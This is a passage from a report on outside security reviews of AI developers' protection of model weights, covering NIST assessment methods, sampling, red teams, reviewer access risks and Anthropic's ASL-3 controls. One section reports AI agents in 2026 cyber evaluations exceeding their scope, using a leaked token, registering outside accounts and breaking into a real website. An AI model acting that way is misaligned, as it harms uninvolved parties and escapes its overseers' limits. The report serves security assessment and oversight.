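NIST's catalogue already requires exfiltration tests, in a passage Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, but each organisation decides how often to run them. Developers who find the cap on data leaving the protected area too tight can, to some extent, adjust their work instead of raising the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the protected area and sending out only what people need, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

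### Good design and reliable operation

In announcing the draft of the current edition, NIST (2021) described the purpose of an assessment as determining how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A reviewer can judge a control's design in an afternoon but needs records to determine whether it worked throughout a period. SOC 2 reports are divided in the same way, with Type I covering the design of controls and Type II also covering whether they worked over a period.

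A developer might require two people to approve every full copy of the weights. This design is sound if the software refuses to copy without two approvals and nobody can approve a request twice. To test whether the rule was followed for a year, the reviewer needs a record of every copy made that year and checks each one for two approvals. A reviewer who starts with the approvals instead will see only approved copies and miss any that bypassed the process.

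The logs also have to be trustworthy. If the administrators who can copy the weights can also edit the logs, a clean log is only weak evidence that those administrators haven't misused their access. Reviewers can compare the logs with other evidence, such as network traffic or the free space on storage systems.

#### Illustration 2: sixty clean samples

A large developer may grant access to its systems thousands of times a year, so reviewers usually check a sample. If they draw 60 of 10,000 grants at random and find a valid approval for each, they still can't conclude that all 10,000 had one.

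If a share *p* of all grants is faulty, the probability that 60 random grants contain no fault is approximately (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the clean sample is therefore compatible with up to almost 490 faulty grants in 10,000. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the reviewers would need a clean sample of 299 grants, and for 0.1 percent, nearly 3,000.

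A single faulty access grant can be enough to expose model weights, whereas an error rate of a few percent may be tolerable where each error does only a little harm. If exactly one of the 10,000 grants went to a thief, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.6 percent chance of including it.

Random samples can also miss short failures. If the developer suspended its approval rule for one weekend while it moved to new servers, and grants were spread evenly over the year, a sample of 60 would contain no grant from that weekend about 72 percent of the time. The reviewers would be more likely to find the suspension by reading the history of changes to the rule.

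NIST doesn't prescribe sample sizes. The basic level of coverage calls for a representative sample, the "focused" level adds specific items that are especially important, and the highest level calls for a "sufficiently large" sample. Reviewers can take the focused approach to weights. If the developer keeps to the SL3 limit of 20 people who can make full copies, the reviewers can check all 20 and use random sampling for less dangerous kinds of access.

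### Checking the developer's evidence or producing new evidence

A report that reviewers "tested" a control can refer to very different amounts of work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, from robustness assessments, in which they run tests using their own methods. The Forum was writing about model safety, but the distinction carries over easily to security.

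A confirmatory assessment can take three forms. One is replication, in which the outsiders repeat the developer's test. For the cap on outgoing data, they would send the same file through the same connection and check whether it transfers at the same speed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders can find mistakes in the original test by following the documented procedure.

In a methodology review, reviewers ask whether the test measured the right thing. For example, the developer may have timed only the main connection and left out the one for backups. Reviewers can spot a badly designed test this way without rerunning it, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that they can't catch faults that appear only when the system is running.

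A holistic review follows the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion. A developer might argue that nobody can steal its weights because the cap on outbound data is low, and that nobody can raise the cap because two people must approve any change. The cap and the approval rule may both work as described, but the argument also assumes that nobody walks out with a disk. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common errors includes overconfidence about what adversaries can't do and treating missing evidence as proof that nothing happened. A developer makes the second error if it concludes that nobody has broken in because its logs show no sign of an intruder.

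Confirmation costs less and exposes less of the system, but the outsiders depend on what the developer chose to test and record. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents show the intended design, which may differ from what the company operates, and that such reviews describe a single point in time. In a robustness assessment, the reviewers might ignore the developer's tests and look for their own way to get a dummy file out, and they could find a route the developer never documented.

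How long a period the evidence covers and whether the reviewers produced it themselves are separate questions. Reviewers can verify a year of the developer's own logs, which gives them evidence of how controls operated over that year without any new test. They can also run a new test in an afternoon, which gives them independent evidence about that afternoon only. A serious review of model weight security probably needs both kinds of evidence, and its report should specify which kind the reviewers had for each important control.

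### Doors, disks and deliveries

Much of the physical review consists of comparing records with what is in the building. NIST's control for physical access, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires organisations to check each person's authorisation before entry, keep access logs, escort visitors, and secure and inventory keys. A reviewer can compare the entry log with the list of current staff and ask to see the keys on the inventory. If a badge opened a door after its owner left the company, that is a finding, even if a colleague was using the badge innocently.

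Reviewers also need to test the entrances. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the double doors that the SL5 draft requires should also have sensors that detect a second person slipping through, and people should need more than one proof of identity to pass. The draft takes its alarm response times from the American rules for intelligence facilities, which allow 5 minutes where sensitive material lies open and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. Reviewers can arrange with the site to trigger an alarm and time the guards' response.

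Maintenance visits are harder to control than ordinary visits because the technician has a good reason to open machines and connect equipment, and the escort may not understand what the technician is doing. Reviewers can pick some repairs from the past year and find out who requested each one, who came, what equipment they brought, which machine they touched, and who checked the machine afterwards. They should check remote maintenance the same way, since the supplier's technician may work on a machine without ever passing a guard.

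Disks need protection until someone has erased or destroyed them. Under NIST's method, assessors check that the organisation has purged important information before disposing of a system. For weights, a reviewer could compare the serial numbers of disks that left service with the records of their destruction and look for the missing ones. A broken disk is a particular problem, because the company may be unable to erase it and the manufacturer may want it back under warranty. Encryption reduces the danger as long as the keys were never stored on the same disk.

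New hardware can bring an attacker's equipment into the building. NIST's catalogue, reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, lists changes in packaging, specifications or factory location as reasons to inspect a component for tampering. The SL5 draft calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests. Few reviewers could inspect thousands of chips themselves, but they can check whether the developer did so and perhaps send a few components to a laboratory.

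The chips can also provide some evidence of their own condition. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the processors that run AI models, to provide a cryptographically signed record of their identity and the basic software they started up with. This would let a reviewer verify a chip without trusting the computer around it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor installed during manufacture can bypass all the other mechanisms, so the record offers less protection against that kind of tampering.

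### Where one company's responsibility ends

A developer may rent machines from a cloud provider, which may rent the building from a data-centre owner. Even if every company does what it promised, a task can go undone because each expected another to do it. The table gives an invented but plausible division of work. Real contracts differ, so reviewers need to read them.

| Task | Developer | Cloud provider | Data-centre owner | What may fall between them |
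|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting people | Names its own staff | Names its technicians | Checks badges at the door | A technician who left keeps a valid badge because nobody told the owner |
| Replacing a failed disk | Encrypts the data | Removes the disk | Stores the scrap until collection | Nobody can show what happened to the disk |
| Receiving new servers | Specifies them | Buys and installs them | Signs for the delivery | Crates stand unguarded overnight |
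| Running the machines | Controls the model's software | Controls the software underneath | None | The provider's administrators are missing from the developer's access list |

In NIST's terms, a "common control" protects several systems at once, and each system inherits it. A guarded entrance to a data centre could be one. A "hybrid control" is partly shared and partly specific to one system. Assessors normally examine a common control once and reuse the result, but *800-53a* tells them to verify that the system does in fact inherit it. For example, the guarded entrance does not protect backups that the developer keeps in another building.

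Where an outside company operates the system, NIST tells assessors to review the contracts and service agreements, and to consider other assessments of that company if they are reliable. The organisation under review often lacks direct control over the provider's protection, or even a clear view of it. To check whether the provider did what it promised in the contract, reviewers need its records, a visit, or a report by someone who had both.

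Under the 2014 edition, an assessment isn't complete until the results for the common controls are available. By that standard, a review of weights on rented machines is incomplete without results for the provider's controls. A developer can make this less likely by securing access for reviewers when it signs the lease, since the provider has less reason to agree afterwards.

Reviewers can find the gaps by following a single object across all the companies. For example, they can choose a disk that failed in March and ask each company in turn for its record of what happened next. They can do the same with a server delivery or a departing technician. They may find that a company has no record, or that two companies each name the other as responsible.

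### What a red team adds

So far, the reviewers have mostly looked at controls one at a time. A red team, which has permission to attack the organisation as a real adversary would, looks for weaknesses that can be combined to reach the weights. An old account, a carelessly granted permission and an unmonitored server may each seem minor, but together they can give an attacker a route to the weights. Reviewers also learn whether the defenders noticed the attack, how long that took, and whether the response cut the attackers off or only closed one of their accounts.

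*800-53a* calls for penetration testers to log everything they do, including how they combined weaknesses, in enough detail that others can verify and reproduce it. The defenders can then compare the log with their own alarms. For this comparison to be fair, few people at the company should know when the exercise takes place. But someone in authority has to know, so that the defenders don't shut down a public service or call the police over a test.

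If the red team reaches a marked dummy file placed where the weights are stored, it has proved that a route existed, but a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't find one in the time and under the rules it was given. *800-53a* therefore suggests viewing penetration tests less as a way to verify security than as a way to find weaknesses and estimate how much effort a break-in would take.

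A real attacker can put in far more effort than the testers. Six testers working for six weeks put in 36 person-weeks. The adversary in the SL5 draft, with the equivalent of 1,000 people, puts in 52,000 person-weeks in a year, over 1,400 times as much. Testers can narrow the gap by starting with an advantage, such as an employee's login or the full design of the network. The result then applies to an attacker who already has that advantage, and doesn't show how hard it is to get.

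Red teams also have to obey the law and the contract, so they can't blackmail an engineer, threaten a family or break into a supplier that hasn't consented. A failed attempt by a red team therefore provides very little evidence about some of the routes a hostile state might prefer. For those routes, reviewers can only examine the controls and judge whether they are adequate.

### Grading findings, recommending repairs and returning

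A long list of findings is of little use to a developer until someone ranks them. A verdict of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" doesn't rank them, and *800-53a* notes that the overall protection may remain intact even if one or several controls fail. For each weakness, reviewers have to consider which attackers could use it, how close it would bring them to the weights, what other barriers remain, how long it existed, and whether there is any sign that someone has already exploited it.

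A finding's severity grade depends on the threat agreed at the start of the review. An old checkpoint that forty employees can open may be a moderate problem if the review covers only outside hackers, who would first have to take over one of the forty accounts. It is severe if the review includes insiders, because any of the forty could already copy the file. The grade also depends on the model's capability, since a thief gains less from an early checkpoint that performs poorly.

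A useful recommendation addresses the cause of a problem as well as the instance the reviewer found. Deleting an exposed checkpoint removes one copy, but the problem will return within weeks if the training software keeps saving checkpoints to a server with loose permissions. It is better for the developer to change where the software saves its files and who can open them. Some repairs take months, so the developer may need a temporary measure, such as monitoring the server more closely.

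Under NIST's method, the assessors identify weaknesses and the organisation's leaders decide which risks to accept. If the leaders have some weaknesses repaired before the report is final, *800-53a* requires the assessors to re-examine the repaired controls before they finish it. This encourages quick repairs, but the final report could then record a control as satisfactory although it was failing when the assessors arrived. A report that gives both results, with dates, shows that the developer's own staff had missed the problem.

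When the reviewers return, they should test the remaining repairs, ideally with the method that exposed the fault. If they found the checkpoint by searching the storage system, a second search is stronger evidence of its deletion than an engineer's message. They also need to examine whatever has changed since the first visit. NIST recommends a targeted assessment after a system changes, concentrating on the controls that the change may have affected. Half a year later, an AI developer may well have a new model and a new cluster, which reviewers would miss if they checked only the old list of repairs.

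## Who can do the review, and how can they be let in safely?

A thorough review requires people who can sample access records, break into networks, inspect data centres and judge what a foreign intelligence service could do. Few organisations, if any, have all of these skills. Reviewers also need some of the access that a thief would want, so a developer has to consider what they might leak as well as what they might find.

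### Five kinds of reviewer

A developer can invite accounting and certification firms, offensive-security companies (which attack their clients' networks by agreement), non-profit AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government agencies, or security staff from rival developers. The table gives a rough comparison, and individual organisations can be better or worse than is typical of their group.

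| Reviewer | Competence | Secret threat intelligence | Likely conflicts of interest | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and certification firms | Strong on records, sampling and whether controls worked over a period; weaker on break-ins | Usually none | The developer pays, and may buy other services from the firm | Large staffs, few of whom know AI clusters |
| Offensive-security companies | Strong on breaking in and combining weaknesses; knowledge of AI varies | Little, though some staff have worked for intelligence agencies | They want the developer's next contract | Many firms, few AI specialists |
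| Non-profit AI evaluators | Strong on models and agents; often less experienced with networks and buildings | Usually none | They depend on developers for access | Small |
| Government agencies | Strong on state attackers and isolated networks | The most of any reviewer | Governments also buy AI, investigate companies and may regulate them | Their teams also test military and civilian agencies |
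| Rival developers | Know the systems best | Whatever they have learned from their own incidents and their governments | They gain from the other company's secrets and from its embarrassment | Busy protecting their own company |

A developer could have an accounting firm check a year of approvals while an offensive-security company looks for a way in, since the two kinds of review complement each other.

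Non-profit evaluators understand how AI agents behave, which matters now that reviewers have to consider whether an agent might steal model weights. But there are few such organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators who send staff to work at a developer may have to take them off other work, such as testing models before release. It adds that growing demand should enlarge the supply of evaluators over time.

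Rival developers know where a training cluster is likely to be weak, but they would also gain the most from what they saw in a review. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats without visiting each other's sites. According to the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), exchanges among peers may also suit companies that are reluctant to tell the government about their security incidents.

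### Why testing against state attackers may need a government

A private red team can imitate only the methods it knows. RAND's experts say most advanced state attacks stay secret, so a private team may miss them.

Mitch and colleagues recommend that US agencies such as the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, help test the security of AI developers. Some government red teams work from classified reports on how hackers from countries such as China and Russia operate. The Defense Department's Cyber Assessment Program, for instance, uses such reports to make its simulated attacks more realistic. Its testers can use a wider range of tools and software flaws without revealing how the government learned of them. They can also use "living-off-the-land" techniques, in which an intruder misuses programs already on the victim's machines.

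Government teams can also take more time. CISA's red team spent eight months on one federal agency, while a typical private engagement lasts two to three months, according to several providers' websites that Mitch and colleagues looked at. A patient intruder may wait weeks between steps to avoid setting off alarms, and a short test can't reproduce that. Government testers also have experience with isolated networks that hold classified information, which resemble the network in the SL5 draft.

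A government test has practical problems too. If the testers used a classified method, secrecy rules may prevent the engineers who must fix the weakness from learning what it was. Mitch and colleagues suggest security clearances for some of the developer's staff, or "tearlines", which are declassified extracts that describe the signs of a threat without revealing the source. Clearances allow closer cooperation, but cleared staff can't freely tell their colleagues what they learn, and they need access to a special secure room. An agency may also withhold a method it wants to keep for its own espionage.

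People in the industry told Mitch and colleagues that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that dealing with so many agencies was confusing. The report therefore proposes a single lead agency for contact with AI developers.

Mitch and colleagues also want the government to help developers vet their employees before and after hiring, much as it already screens transport workers. A developer could presumably ask for the same checks on outside reviewers, who may see as much as an employee does.

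These offers would be voluntary. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches to AI security, and voluntary cooperation ranks lowest for the security it would achieve, because it helps only in particular areas and only at companies that take part.

### How a review can leak

Every reviewer is another person who could be bribed or deceived, and usually brings another device and set of notes. Six reviewers who could copy the weights would add 30 percent to the 20 people SL3 allows to do so. Reviewers rarely need that ability, since they can use a dummy file to test whether the weights could be stolen by a particular route. But they do need network diagrams, access lists and logs, which would help a thief find the weights.

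Letting evaluators work remotely adds risks. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer often has to expose login credentials over the internet, and then depends on the security of the evaluators' own network. Stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation, and leaked keys can remain valid for months.

The report may be the most dangerous thing that a review produces, because a list of 30 unfixed weaknesses, graded by severity, could save an attacker months of exploration. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the detailed findings on its own machines and giving each team only the findings it has to fix. Fixing the weaknesses quickly also helps, since the list loses most of its value to an attacker once they are fixed.

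Courts can also force the disclosure of a report. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can't rule out such an order, but it can require the reviewers to notify the developer of any demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to treat sensitive material as confidential.

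### RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these risks in the case of outsiders who test AI models. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and had Google's support. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from frontier developers, evaluation organisations and cybersecurity. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

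The paper's main product is the Access-Risk Matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. The table shows the part of the matrix most relevant to infrastructure reviews.

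| Type of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals, including weights | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing its internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
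| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk, since even someone who can only ask the model questions might collect enough answers to train an imitation of it. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user.

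Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, public incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative. Developers disclose few incidents, so many of the paper's examples come from outside AI evaluation and some of the threats remain hypothetical. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and developers to collect data from real evaluations and use it to revise the matrix.

#### Ordinary failures

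Much of the paper concerns problems familiar to any company that uses outside contractors. Hurel and colleagues single out stolen credentials and access that nobody revoked, because these make almost every other attack easier. For example, in August 2025, Google reported that hackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The hackers used the tokens to enter those databases and search for more passwords and keys.

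Outsiders can also cause a leak without any break-in. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers but did not keep control of the files. The complete model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

The remedies are familiar as well:

- Reviewers log in with hardware security keys and get only the permissions that their task requires.
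- Their credentials expire automatically, and someone checks for dormant accounts.
- The developer records their sessions and looks for unusual activity.
- The contract sets an end date, requires the destruction of data and obliges each side to report a breach.
- The evaluators pass a check of their own security before they get access.

Hurel and colleagues assign the technical measures to developers, and nearly all the others to developers and evaluators jointly. The security check on evaluators is probably a burden for small organisations, but SL3 protection does little for a developer whose reviewers keep their notes on a network that an amateur could break into.

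For the field, the paper recommends a common vocabulary for levels of access, regular exchange of information about incidents, and shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access. Developers and evaluators now settle these matters case by case. Hurel and colleagues also want AI evaluators to work more closely with cybersecurity professionals, who have managed such risks for decades.

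#### What carries over to infrastructure reviews

The paper covers access to closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer doesn't publish, and leaves out access by government regulators. A security reviewer needs different access from a model evaluator. Someone testing whether a model can help build a weapon has to query it, perhaps with its safeguards off. A security reviewer may never query the model but needs details the evaluator doesn't, such as which door leads to the servers.

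The row on computing infrastructure is therefore the most relevant. It has a medium rating for model theft and high ratings for stolen credentials and for access that outlasts the review. Hurel and colleagues describe infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. The ordinary remedies apply to security reviews with little change. The ratings for evaluation results may be too low for a security review, because its report can describe a route to the weights rather than weaknesses in how the model behaves.

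### When outside tests reached real systems

In July 2026, two outside tests of models' hacking skills spread beyond their intended limits, as OpenAI (2026) described in August. The tests were not reviews of OpenAI's own security, but they show how reviewers can cause harm without hostile intent.

The UK's AI Security Institute built simulated networks for AI agents to attack. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with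 outside companies. The evaluation began on 25 July. The institute discovered the activity on 28 July, when its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained the problem within about an hour.

Irregular, the security firm, ran the other test. It had meant to keep its test environment off the internet and told the models that they had no connection, but a configuration error gave them one. The target's invented name happened to match a real website, so a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used login credentials for it. OpenAI says the model exploited a basic flaw.

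Irregular paused these evaluations, informed the affected parties and added safeguards to the test environment. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it permits internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it requires of testers on isolation, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test. It also wants clearer rules for reporting incidents. These were still plans when OpenAI announced them, and the whole account comes from OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues mention similar incidents in cyber tests of models from Anthropic and Meta.

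A security firm that uses AI agents for its own penetration tests could have the same problem. An agent told to reach a developer's weights might attack a cloud supplier that never consented. Written instructions offer limited protection because they can be wrong or incomplete. Irregular's models were wrongly told they were offline, and the institute's agents had incomplete rules. It is safer to block every address outside the scope at the network level and have a person watch the traffic.

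### Assessors inside the developer's offices

Charnock and colleagues propose bringing reviewers to the developer's systems. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting such assessments. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have already worked on site at OpenAI for six days.

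The proposal concentrates on the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. Assessors would examine how the company monitors these agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models behave as intended. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work:

- **Systems.** Assessors could test live monitoring software and the closed environments that contain agents.
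- **People.** They could interview engineers, attend relevant meetings and read internal messages.
- **Documents.** They could read incident reports, activity logs and the company's own assessments.

The assessors would compare these sources with each other. If, according to a document, the company monitors 95 percent of agent activity, for example, an assessor could send test activity through the system and ask an engineer what falls into the other 5 percent. Assessors would have access to relevant information by default, and the developer would have to give them a specific reason for any refusal.

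Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, because companies change their models and safeguards too often for occasional visits to be enough. Where that isn't yet feasible, they suggest periodic visits of flexible length, with further visits after serious incidents. A permanent presence costs more and may make assessors too friendly with their hosts. To counter that friendliness, the assessors' colleagues who don't work at the developer could review the findings.

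Charnock and colleagues include the protection of model weights in their proposal only as an extension, which would begin with fixed-length pilots. Assessors might read internal security documents and attack live security systems, playing an outside hacker or a misaligned model inside the company. Charnock and colleagues think nobody could do this properly through a remote interface. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment even of the security controls on internal agents. They also acknowledge that developers may hesitate to show outsiders such sensitive settings.

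Assessors would first share their full findings with the developer. A named senior employee responsible for safety would have to oversee the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The assessors would also publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer would publish a response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Charnock and colleagues eventually want a route to a government body for especially serious concerns that the developer's own oversight has failed to resolve. They expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

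### Keeping secrets from rivals

Developers worry that reviewers will take valuable knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues concede that on-site work can increase this risk in one respect, because assessors may overhear conversations or notice projects outside their scope. Some of what they learn, such as how engineers approach a difficult problem, is never recorded in a file to which the company could restrict access.

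They reply that a developer controls its own offices much better than an evaluator's network. It can issue the laptops, escort visitors, keep assessors away from unrelated projects and record what they open. It can forbid copies from leaving the building, and either have lawyers check the assessors' notes or place the notes with a neutral custodian. For a security review, this also means the list of weaknesses never has to leave the company's machines.

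These measures protect files better than they protect what assessors remember. To reduce the risk of assessors passing on what they know, Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, vetting and a cooling-off period before an assessor may join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough terms, assessors could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. This is reasonable for individuals who change jobs, but less so for an evaluation organisation with staff at several developers at once, which would probably need separate teams and records for each. Cooling-off periods also make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts.

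Redacting the report in stages would limit what becomes public. The developer would see the full report, a government body would receive a largely unredacted version if a concern were escalated to it, and the public would get a version without sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive information from the public version, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The assessors would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

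Confidentiality measures can also weaken a review. A developer that holds the assessors' laptops and notes could delay access to evidence or see which problem they are pursuing. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much such control can undermine the assessors' independence, or at least the public's belief in it. Leaving the notes with a neutral custodian avoids part of the problem, if the assessors can get them back without the developer's permission.

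## Which reviews have AI developers invited, and what did they publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outsiders to examine parts of their security or their internal controls, and Google and Meta have taken part in a related exercise. A fair account of these reviews must distinguish what each company promised, what it or its reviewers say happened, what they published, and what an outsider confirmed. The findings outsiders have published from these reviews concern model behaviour and the monitoring of AI agents. None of these publications is a full report of an invited review of weight security. Anthropic has described in some detail how it protects its weights, but it wrote that description itself.

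| Developer | Promised | Done | Published | Confirmed by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent audits and simulated attacks; embedded evaluators | By its own account, outside audits of the design of its controls | Its own description of the controls | General security certificates |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | A pilot on the monitoring of AI agents; four further agreements | A summary of the pilot, which OpenAI could redact | Vulnerabilities in the monitoring, but not their repair |
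| Google and Meta | Access for a pilot by METR | The pilot, on the risks of internal AI agents | METR's report | METR's conclusions about those agents |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protection a model gets to what the model can do. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on Anthropic's own scale that is different from RAND's SL3. Anthropic meant ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the level as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures.

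ASL-3 covers both misuse of a model by customers and theft of its weights. The security half requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. These include politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. The requirement does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-like resources that can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws.

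Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. That is a reasonable way to set priorities if the worry is weapons. The reasoning is weaker when a state wants to use the weights to catch up in AI, because it would benefit from the theft even if the model added nothing to its weapons expertise.

The company considered six routes to the weights. An attacker might compromise an employee's device, corrupt a supplier's software, break into an office or coerce someone, or attack servers in the cloud. Once inside, the attacker could try to extend limited access and finally send the data out. Against these routes Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, of which it describes four at some length:

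- **Two-party authorisation.** An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.
- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Its security systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual traffic.
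- **Approved software only.** Employees' devices run only programs on an approved list, which stops many simple kinds of malware.
- **Checks on code changes.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and engineers have to sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

The second measure is the least common of the four, and Anthropic called its version preliminary in May 2025. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, but it didn't claim they were that low yet. Anthropic reported a more immediate benefit: setting the limits made engineers work out how data was leaving the company's systems. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

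Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the limit, so readers can't tell whether a theft would take closer to minutes or months. There may be a good reason for keeping the figure secret, since a thief who knows the limit can stay below it.

An outsider would also want to know whether any exceptions to two-party authorisation affected access to the weights. Anthropic listed resolving and reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Every large company has some of these, and Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning them.

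Anthropic's policy anticipated that ASL-3 would need 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic reported an actual share of 5.2 percent, just inside that range. How much this means depends on which jobs count as closely related.

### What outsiders checked at Anthropic

Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy includes the plans for ASL-3 that the company published in October 2024 and described as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). The plans were to hire a range of outside red teams and penetration testers, and to simulate attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. The company also planned to sweep its premises regularly for surveillance devices and to set up decoys, including fake model weights.

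The policy in force in May 2025 was more specific about independent scrutiny. Anthropic expected outsiders to validate its analysis of threats and risks, and an audit to check samples of evidence on whether the controls worked in practice. It also expected well-known red-teamers who had won recognition in competitions to run broad tests periodically. Together these would make a strong review, with evidence about how the controls were designed, how they operated over time, and how well they resisted an attack.

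The requirement was weaker than it appears from this list. Anthropic had to develop plans for such audits and share the findings with management, but it did not have to tell the public anything about the results.

Anthropic says outside auditors examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. It also says an outside partner checked its threat analysis and that penetration testers regularly attack its infrastructure. The company doesn't name the firm that audited the design or say what it suggested. It lists its certificates and attestations, which include SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) and CSA STAR Level 2, a Cloud Security Alliance scheme. These involved real audits, but the audits didn't assess whether the controls would stop a specified attacker.

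An audit of a design is also less useful once the design has changed, and Anthropic changed this one in response to the audit. A later review would have to check whether the improved controls then worked for a year. Anthropic said that it would keep inviting outsiders to examine how effective its measures are, and that it wanted to consult them more often. Readers have Anthropic's word that the early audits took place and were useful, but not the auditors' own conclusions.

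### The disputed case of a cloud partner's staff

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders its ASL-3 security standard excluded. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

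"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access, not their skill. An insider who has permanent access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. A basic insider has neither. An engineer who may ask to use the weights is therefore out of scope, even if the engineer is an amateur thief who acts alone. Two-party authorisation still applies to that engineer, but Anthropic can meet its standard without being able to stop such a person.

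The footnote is harder to apply to people who work for other companies. Anthropic's models also run on partners' machines. If an administrator at a cloud company can reach the servers that run Claude, does the standard require Anthropic to be protected against that administrator?

Someone who thinks so can point to the main text, which puts corporate espionage teams in scope and requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the criteria in a partner's environment. The exclusion refers to "internal employees", and the administrator isn't an employee of Anthropic. A cloud company that develops its own AI models might also have a commercial motive to look at a rival's models.

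The opposite reading is that the administrator is a sophisticated insider at a partner, and so out of scope. The definition in the footnote depends on access to the systems that process the weights, which the administrator has. It would be odd to exclude Anthropic's own trusted engineers but include a stranger with the same access. In a mixed case, a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, recruits an administrator who is out of scope.

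Anthropic has said publicly that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, logs for later audit, penetration tests and approval for access. These requirements apply to partners and do not specify which of the partners' employees Anthropic itself must be able to defend against.

Outsiders can't tell from published documents whether Anthropic met its own standard. A reviewer could establish the facts by reading the contracts, obtaining the cloud company's list of administrators and testing what those administrators can see. Even then, the verdict would depend on how the reviewer read the footnote, which Anthropic wrote, and two reviewers with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

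### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 audit clause can't be relied on to show what the company now requires of itself. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed.

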